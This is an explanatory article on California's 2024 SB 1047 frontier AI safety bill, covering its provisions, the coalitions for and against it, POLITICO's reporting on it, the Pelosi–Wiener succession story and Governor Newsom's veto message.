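# POLITICO's coverage of California's SB 1047 and state frontier AI bills

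## What was SB 1047, and how does POLITICO cover a bill like it?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. POLITICO, a news company that covers politics and policy, covered the bill in its California and national newsletters and on its news desk. This account of that coverage draws on pages that cite or quote POLITICO, not on its own articles.

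Wiener had introduced a precursor, SB 294, in September 2023. It was an "intent bill", which announces a plan to legislate. Wiener said that SB 1047 drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and that he proposed a state bill because Congress had not passed an AI safety law. California had already legislated ahead of Congress on consumer privacy and net neutrality.

### Which models the bill covered

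Almost everything in SB 1047 depended on the term "covered model". The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), the bill's compute threshold, and that computation cost more than $100 million. The developer would reasonably estimate the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training.

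Suppose 10^24 operations cost $750,000. A lab that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations spends $150 million, and the bill covers the model. A second lab uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations and spends $90 million. Its model exceeds the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so the bill doesn't cover it. The two thresholds are equivalent only if 10^24 operations cost exactly $1 million. When computing is cheaper than that, the cost threshold determines which models are covered, and a model of a given size can fall outside the bill because prices fell.

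The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model by training it on further data. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. If it spent more than $10 million but used less computation, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the duties stayed with the original developer. Under the bill's wording, a startup that spent $500,000 fine-tuning someone else's model did not turn it into a new covered model or a derivative by doing so.

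SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the bill's compute thresholds by regulation by January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have included a member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and an expert in AI safety. The dollar thresholds were set in the statute and would have risen only with inflation.

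### What counted as a critical harm

The duties all aimed at preventing "critical harm", the bill's term for a short list of disasters that a model causes or materially enables:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
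- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definitions set no number for "mass casualties", and the last item was open-ended. But the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger software system to which the model had not materially contributed. So a developer would not have been in breach just because its chatbot repeated a textbook's account of a pathogen.

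### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company then had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

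The bill's "full shutdown" requirement covered only training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controlled. If a company had published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it did not have to be able to shut down a copy that someone else was running.

A second set of duties applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training and testing. "Reasonable care" is a standard term in negligence law, and a court judging it could consider whether a company's protocol was better or worse than those of competitors with comparably powerful models.

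The bill also required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

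The whistleblower section applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. Employees could tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer could not stop or punish them, even if the model was too small to be covered and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers had the same protection. The bill also required companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

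The bill also required data center operators whose computing clusters could perform at least 10^20 operations per second to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down what those customers were running. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

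Under the bill, the attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages and court orders. Civil penalties against developers were available only in cases of actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million for the $150 million model in the example above.

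Separately, the bill set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, and to report by January 2026. Those provisions would take effect only if a later state budget funded them.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, in a stricter form than the version legislators later passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the March version, describes a compute threshold but no $100 million test. The bill could also cover a smaller model if developers could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one above the threshold. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, then certify that finding under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The analysis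 also lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors, meaning outside groups that promoted the bill.

Few legislators opposed SB 1047 in the early votes. LegiScan, which tracks state legislation, lists the results through early July on its *Votes* page. The last two rows of the table are the final floor votes.

| Date (2024) | Body | Ayes | Noes |
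|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

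The bill's text changed repeatedly as it moved through the legislature. An Assembly committee analysis proposed placing the Frontier Model Division under a Board of Frontier Models and requiring third-party audits from 2028. On 15 August, Wiener amended the bill heavily in response to advice from industry. His amendments abolished the division but kept the board, dropped the penalty of perjury, and required companies to send their compliance statements to the attorney general. By the final text, the start of audits had moved up to 2026, and a developer's basic obligation had changed from giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harm to taking "reasonable care".

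The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 ayes and 16 noes on SB 1047, although early news reports gave other totals. It also shows that 13 of the 77 members who voted on the next bill that afternoon have no recorded vote on SB 1047. In the Senate, support fell only from 32 votes in May to 30, but the noes rose from one to nine.

Newsom had a month to decide and vetoed the bill on 29 September. Legislators had until 30 November to override the veto but did not.

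### POLITICO's newsletters, readers and owner

Robert Allbritton, a banker and media executive, founded POLITICO in 2007. John Harris and Jim VandeHei left the Washington Post to become its editor-in-chief and executive editor. POLITICO was meant to cover politics quickly and in detail, much as ESPN covers sports. A state bill gives such a newsroom plenty to report, since every committee vote, amendment and letter to the governor is a small piece of news for the people working on the bill.

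POLITICO publishes much of this reporting in free email newsletters. The original, Playbook, began in June 2007 as an early-morning digest of Washington politics, and by 2016 more than 100,000 people read it daily, including lobbyists and members of Congress. California Playbook covers Sacramento politics in the same way, and Digital Future Daily is the national newsletter on technology and policy. Sponsors help pay for the newsletters. In 2017, a week's sponsorship of the Washington Playbook cost between $50,000 and $60,000.

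POLITICO Pro, a paid service started in 2010, sells detailed policy news by subject. Subscriptions cost from the high four figures to the high six figures, depending on the number of users and subjects, which is too expensive for most private readers. The natural buyers are organizations with business before government. The US federal government is also a customer, and spent about $8 million on Pro and other POLITICO services in fiscal year 2024. Pro brought in around half of the company's revenue in 2015, the latest year for which a figure was found. POLITICO announced a California edition of Pro in 2018 and later launched it.

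The German publisher Axel Springer bought POLITICO in October 2021 for more than $1 billion. Axel Springer has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

POLITICO also uses AI in its own products. During 2024 it published AI-generated summaries of events such as the Democratic National Convention and the presidential debates. Wired later reported that the tool had made up quotes, misspelled names and used wording that broke POLITICO's editorial standards. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, POLITICO announced a partnership with Capital AI, a startup backed by Y Combinator, which had opposed the bill. Capital AI was to build a tool that summarized POLITICO's journalism for Pro subscribers. A wider set of AI tools for subscribers, the Policy Intelligence Assistant, followed in March 2025.

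The company's journalists objected to how management had done this. Their union, part of the Communications Workers of America, has a contract that requires POLITICO to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI products that "materially and substantively" affect members' work. The union took the company to arbitration in July 2025. Later that year the arbitrator ruled for the journalists, finding that management had violated key safeguards on adopting AI.

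## Who fought over SB 1047, and what did POLITICO report about them?

POLITICO covered SB 1047 five days after Wiener introduced it, in Lara Korte's California Playbook newsletter of 12 February 2024, "A brewing battle over AI". A later reference article on the bill cites that newsletter for the names of the three sponsors. It cites four more POLITICO newsletters from 2024 for who joined each side, from an advocacy group in May to Hollywood actors in September.

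### The supporters

The sponsors had different reasons for promoting the bill. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had organized a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth movement that campaigns on AI. Economic Security California Action worried about market power. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the cloud computing and large models that startups needed. It also backed a ban on price discrimination that was in an early version of the bill but not in the final text.

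In April the committee's staff listed 41 organizations in support and nine against. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups and small technology firms. All nine opponents were associations, such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic were on neither list.

The best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Hinton told the committee that nobody had predicted how far AI would progress, and that the risks required "legislation with real teeth". Bengio said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* that companies racing for market share would not solve the risks on their own, and that "we simply can't let them grade their own homework".

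Other supporters tried to separate the bill from fears of rogue machines. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm said in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that a person could support it just because AI might help hackers take down infrastructure or help someone design a biological weapon. Dan Hendrycks, the center's founder, argued that most companies already tested their models to comply with Biden's executive order. He wanted to make the testing a legal requirement because a later president could rescind the order, according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024).

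### The opponents

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that the bill dealt in "speculative fiction" and made developers guard against every conceivable harm, including harm by other people using their models. The committee's staff answered that the industry's own leaders had warned of extinction. That was a fair reply to the first complaint but didn't address the second, though the staff also suggested that Wiener make developers' duties clearer.

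The reference article cites "The AI Safety Fog of War", the 2 May issue of POLITICO's Digital Future Daily, as evidence that the advocacy group Alliance for the Future opposed SB 1047. It also cites two issues of POLITICO's California Playbook: "Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento" (21 June) for the opposition of Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and Korte's "Big Tech and the little guy" (26 June) for the positions of Meta and Microsoft.

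Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to Wiener that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Microsoft proposed amendments but told KQED in August that it had taken no position and would prefer a federal law. Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers long letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that the three companies had said little about the whistleblower protections.

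The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also known as a16z, told Wiener in a letter of 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the US lead in AI. Each side also questioned the other's motives. Hendrycks said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things", a reference to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk.

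Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, objected that the state should regulate harmful applications, such as deepfake pornography, and leave the underlying technology alone. Wiener replied that other bills that year covered deepfakes and discrimination, and that "you can't do everything in one bill." Fei-Fei Li, also at Stanford, argued in an essay that the bill would harm the country's AI ecosystem.

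The most direct answer to Ng came from Anthropic, which didn't yet support the bill. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that courts would not blame the manufacturer if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look into catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. If that is right, it makes sense to regulate the model as well as its applications.

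### Would the bill have hurt startups?

The trade group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill favored large companies. It said a startup that trained a new frontier model would take on all the duties, while a company that adapted an existing model would have fewer. Wiener replied that the duties applied only to a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million, and that most AI startups would have "zero new duties".

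When Wiener first said this in the spring, the bill had no cost threshold yet, and he was describing what such a model cost at the time. A startup could have come under the bill later as computing got cheaper. The critics had a reasonable point until Wiener added the threshold, which exempted startups with small training budgets from the developer duties.

Some objections continued after the text they addressed had changed. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, complained in July that officials could "move the threshold up or down". They could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million one. Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to report safety incidents in every version of their models. The Legislature's final text limits this requirement to versions that the developer controls.

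Ng thought the bill would hurt startups indirectly, because the threat of lawsuits would stop large companies from sharing their models with them. No cost threshold could address that concern. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, made the same argument. Whether they were right depends on how the bill treated open models.

### Could developers have faced criminal charges?

Early versions of the bill did carry a criminal penalty. Their perjury clause made it a crime to knowingly make a false certification, but not to make an honest mistake. The March version also protected developers who made good-faith errors, as long as they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until they complied.

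The California Chamber of Commerce went further, claiming that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models altogether. It said they faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to judge whether a model would have dangerous capabilities before training it, but could only find out by training it. The chamber was right that this requirement was circular, and a California State Assembly committee, whose staff called it confusing, removed it in June. But the requirement would not have stopped training, because a developer that couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities could still train the model if it put safeguards in place.

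The final text has no perjury penalty and lets the attorney general bring only civil actions. Its definition of critical harm mentions crimes, but it is describing a model's behavior. An executive who committed fraud could still have been prosecuted under other laws.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the state could sue before anything went wrong. Wiener wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected safety and a catastrophe followed, and KQED reported something similar about the August amendments. But the final text allowed civil penalties for an imminent threat, and the attorney general could ask a court for an order against any violation, even if nobody had been hurt.

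### What would have happened to open models?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open software or AI, supported safe development but asked Wiener to change the bill so that it would not harm the open-source community.

Much of the early alarm was about the shutdown requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce said developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models, which would make it hard to release them openly. The Assembly committee's staff replied in June that users' downloads would "not contain an immutable kill switch". The final text required shutdown only for copies the developer controlled, which is consistent with the staff's reply.

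Liability is a harder question. The duty of reasonable care extended to a model's derivatives, and developers had to consider in their tests what would happen if someone removed the safeguards. A company that has published a model's weights can't fix a problem later or cut off a dangerous user, as it could if it sold access to the model on its own servers, so it would have had to be more confident before release.

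The Assembly staff had doubts about this themselves. According to leaked figures, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI advised that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less text. Under the June version, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else's fine-tuning reached nearly a third of the computation that made a model covered by the bill. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across that range.

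The final standard of reasonable care was easier to meet than a guarantee. thezvi pointed out in the commentary *Guide to SB 1047* that developers did not have to prove anything or prevent every harm. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, went further and argued that the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular.

So LeCun's claim was too strong for most open models, which cost far less than $100 million to train. For the largest ones, such as future versions of Meta's Llama, the bill would have made release legally riskier, and Meta might have held some back. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face added that nonprofits and groups of researchers might also train models this large. The final text would have covered them, because its definition of a developer included associations and groups of people acting together.

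### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic changed its position over the summer. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that regulation of this kind was coming too early. In its July letter, headed "support if amended", the company promised its support only if legislators made all of its changes. It mainly asked the state to stop prescribing safety measures in advance and instead hold companies liable if their poor safety practices contributed to a catastrophe.

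| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but some powers went to the Government Operations Agency |
| Consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when judging reasonable care | Done |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Done |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Done |
| Before any harm, act only on missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly done: limits on penalties, but court orders for any violation |
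| Remove the customer checks for data centers | Not done |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Not done: 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Not done |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. The company thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". Amodei liked that companies would have to publish safety plans and be honest about them, since at the time nothing stopped them from making misleading statements. The August letter links to a copy of the July letter on POLITICO Pro's website. The Los Angeles Times counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters but also noted, more accurately, that the letter was not an endorsement.

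OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its own letter, marked "oppose", on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that AI affected national security and competitiveness, so Congress should regulate it rather than leave companies with "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but doubted Congress would pass one.

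Anthropic agreed that in theory the federal government might be best placed to handle these risks. But it thought that serious misuse could be possible within one to three years and that Congress would not act in time. The two companies disagreed mostly about whether California could safely wait.

Anthropic became more critical of SB 1047 over time. In August 2024, it praised the bill for leaving the details of safety plans to companies, although it still had concerns about audits and court orders. When it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's 2025 successor bill, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047.

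### The campaign for a signature

As the bill neared Newsom's desk, its supporters tried to show that it had backing outside the AI safety movement. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, said on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI sent a letter asking Newsom to sign it. Some of them were contradicting their employers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also wrote to him.

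The reference article cites the 17 September issue of California Playbook, "Act natural", by Korte and Dustin Gardiner, as evidence that the actors Mark Ruffalo, Sean Astin and Rosie Perez supported the bill. A week later, more than 120 Hollywood figures had signed a statement in favor of it.

### What the polls asked

Both sides commissioned polls, with widely different results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, ran three in California. Support was around 59 percent in July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent in late August. The reference article cites a POLITICO Pro newsletter for the July poll and the 28 August California Playbook for the late August poll. The table gives the wording of the late August poll and three others.

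| Commissioned by | What the question told people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Companies must test the most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" against dangers such as biological weapons | 77% support |
| Economic Security Project, a group linked to a sponsor (national poll) | Almost the same, plus the fact that the legislature had passed the bill | 78% support |
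| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (late August) | Companies must run safety tests and are liable for catastrophic harm if they took no proper precautions | About 70% support |
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new agency would decide how companies develop AI, small startups could pay huge fines, and companies might leave | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |

The chamber's wording was the least accurate. The chamber said small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The bill's penalty caps allowed fines of that size, but a company that could spend more than $100 million on training is hardly a small startup, and the bill did not fine developers just for ignoring an official's orders.

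The questions from the bill's supporters were closer to its text but also one-sided. They described frightening disasters and reasonable precautions, and few people would oppose safety testing for a machine that might help make a biological weapon. They didn't mention compliance costs or any argument against the bill.

The Center for AI Safety's result and the chamber's differ by 49 points. Most respondents had probably never read the bill, so they were reacting to the pollster's description, and the two descriptions had almost nothing in common. Wording could easily explain most of the gap, but none of these polls measured its effect by giving each description to a random half of the same sample. The high numbers are good evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety testing, but weaker evidence that they wanted this bill.

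## Why did Pelosi and Newsom oppose the bill?

SB 1047's most prominent Democratic opponents were members of Congress from California. They intervened in August 2024, when the bill had passed the Senate once and was close to a final vote in the Assembly.

### The letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles federal AI legislation. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that there were no standard tests yet for whether a model could cause critical harm, so the bill would base companies' liability on guidance that didn't exist. She thought it focused on hypothetical disasters and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open models, or would withhold models from California, as Meta had just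 done in Europe. Lofgren liked the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the bill addressed tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, and listed nine other bills covering the harms she thought he had neglected. He found it "puzzling" that she thought the bill was moving quickly, since he had published an outline almost a year earlier. On leaving the matter to Congress, he said that it had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from banning TikTok.

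Wiener was right about the shutdown rule. Lofgren had warned that it would scare off entrepreneurs who wanted to build on a model, but it covered only copies that the developer controlled and could already switch off. Wiener and Lofgren were closer on testing standards than they sounded. Wiener conceded that NIST, the federal standards agency, had only draft standards, but argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never act. His answer on companies leaving California was incomplete. The duties applied to any developer doing business in the state, so moving its head office would not have exempted a company, but Lofgren's example was a company that had withheld a product.

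On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* names four of them: Lofgren, Anna Eshoo of Palo Alto, Ro Khanna of Santa Clara and Scott Peters of San Diego. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on a state bill. Their reasons were largely the same as Lofgren's. Roll Call (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

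An Assembly committee adopted Wiener's heavy amendments the same day, so the eight had criticized a text that was about to change. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas. They welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill. They preferred to stop people from building biological or chemical weapons through federal controls on the physical tools. They also pointed out that Californians could still download an open model published in another state. Any state law has this problem, but it is smaller than it seems because only a developer with no business in California could have ignored the bill.

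Their letter also discussed preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against preemption, but they thought AI safety was different because the United States was competing with China and would have to negotiate international rules.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and San Francisco's representative, issued her own statement at about the same time. The Benton Institute listed it on 17 August as *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful". As quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, she gave fewer reasons than Lofgren and relied mostly on Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had criticized the bill. Wiener replied that every large AI lab had already promised to run the tests the bill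 required. He had a point, but unlike those promises, the bill would have let the attorney general sue.

### POLITICO's succession story

According to Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, POLITICO reported that Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat and might one day run against her daughter Christine for it. On 29 August, the day after the Assembly passed the bill, Pelosi denied on KQED's radio program Forum that this had anything to do with her opposition. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of POLITICO, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*.

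These accounts leave it unclear whether POLITICO suggested a motive. Brice credits it only with reporting the possible contest, while KQED's wording could mean that it did both. KQED's *'Urgent for Our Democracy'* had already named Wiener and Christine Pelosi as hopefuls for the seat in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

Pelosi may have had a family reason to want Wiener weakened: the columnist cwnevius has raised the possibility that she wanted to pass her seat to her daughter. Consistent with that suspicion, NOTUS reported that in May 2026 she dropped her earlier decision to stay out of the race for the seat and endorsed one of Wiener's rivals, Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors.

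But the bad feeling by then has a simpler explanation. Wiener had declared his candidacy on 22 October 2025, when Pelosi had not yet said whether she would run again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prominent California Senator Makes Bid for Pelosi House Seat* (2025). Mission Local (2026) reported that her camp took it poorly. That quarrel could explain the endorsement even if the 2024 bill played no part.

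The other House members are better evidence about 2024. None of the eight was defending a San Francisco seat, and Lofgren argued against the bill more than a week before Pelosi did. So a California Democrat could oppose SB 1047 without caring who succeeded Pelosi. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, whom KQED called a longtime ally of Wiener, also wanted more work on the bill. She is a less useful comparison because she was reportedly considering a run for Pelosi's seat by November 2025.

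Pelosi had also helped Wiener before. In September 2018 she appeared with him to support his state net neutrality bill and praised his "great leadership" (Nancy Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018). So she had no general objection to California regulating technology ahead of Congress. Her support then reveals less about her motives in 2024, because in 2018 Wiener was a fairly new state senator and hardly a rival. Her stated reasons are enough to explain her position. A family interest may have contributed, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

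### Did the contest happen?

Christine Pelosi never ran for her mother's House seat. On 10 November 2025, days after Nancy Pelosi announced her retirement, Christine said she would run for the state Senate instead. "I like the thought of paving my own path," she told the New York Times, according to NOTUS's *Christine Pelosi Decides Against Running for Mother's Congressional Seat*. She wanted Wiener's seat. His term ran until 2028, as the Washington Examiner's *Christine Pelosi running for California state Senate* noted, so the seat would open early only if he won her mother's.

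Wiener won the congressional seat. *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026) reports that Chan conceded on 4 November 2026, when she trailed 44.5 percent to 55.5 percent in a partial count. POLITICO had been right about Wiener's ambition, but the family contest it had raised as a possibility did not happen.

The result was not a verdict on SB 1047, because voters who opposed AI regulation had nobody to vote for. Miller's *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (2026) reported that Chan also wanted to rein in AI, and that the candidates clashed over which of them would regulate it most aggressively. Wiener's campaign also had more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a pro-regulation nonprofit that receives substantial funding from Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco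 seat, vows quick push* (2026). An election in 2026 can't show why Pelosi opposed a bill in 2024, but it does show that defying her over SB 1047 hadn't ruined Wiener in his own city.

Wiener now wants a strong federal AI regulator and has pointed to a proposal by Khanna, one of the eight who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

### What Newsom's veto message argued

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. That's a fair criticism of any compute threshold, because the compute used to train a model only indirectly measures what it can do. It's an odd reason for a veto, though, because a law that misses some dangerous models still covers others, and the veto left California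 without these safeguards for any of them. The objection would justify a veto only if the false sense of security did more harm than the lack of safeguards, and Newsom didn't argue that.

He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This was misleading, because the bill's safety duties fell on the model's developer and concerned critical harm. A shop would not have taken on those duties by using a covered model to answer customers' emails.

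This complaint reflected an older disagreement about whether to regulate models or their applications. thezvi argued in a commentary on the veto that people can use a capable general model for almost anything once it is public, and that a state can't enforce limits on use against terrorists or foreign governments. That seems right for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Rules on use make more sense for harms such as those from a biased hiring tool, where the user is an identifiable business that the state can fine.

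Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". But he wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a phrase he didn't define. Presumably he meant studying how quickly AI's capabilities were growing and fitting the rules to that. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support "patently absurd". He had given Lofgren some evidence of growing danger, including a biosecurity tester's account of how much the models had improved in a year. There was less evidence on how best to test models, and Newsom could reasonably have asked for more.

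Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, whereas the House members wanted California to leave the issue to Congress. Lofgren praised the veto the same day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue.

Newsom also made an economic argument in the message. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. To show that he was not against regulation, he pointed to more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. He also announced that Li, the critic whom Pelosi had cited, would help the state develop guardrails for AI, along with two other academics, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes.

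### Lobbying, Congress and ambition

Many of the bill's supporters didn't believe the main objection. thezvi pointed out that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks before he faulted it for leaving out smaller models, and argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time for changes. Newsom generally takes no public position on pending bills, so his public silence proves little, but his staff could have raised the problem privately.

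The case for industry influence rests partly on lobbying and campaign donations. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, and that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant, Jason Kinney, as a lobbyist.

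This shows that the industry had access to Newsom, but not that access led him to oppose the bill. The lobbying total covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. Newsom had also signed laws that technology companies fought, including a 2024 limit on "addictive feeds" for children that Chamber of Progress opposed. The industry was also divided on SB 1047, with Musk in favor and Anthropic cautiously positive.

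Friedland (2024), in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that observers saw both lobbying and congressional opposition as key factors. The two were hard to separate, since eight business and policy groups cited the House members' letter when they requested a veto in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

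Newsom wrote in his veto message that federal experts were developing guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the same eight words Lofgren had used in her letter to Wiener. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that whoever drafted the message had read the members' arguments. It doesn't show whether those arguments changed Newsom's mind or just gave him words for a decision he had already made.

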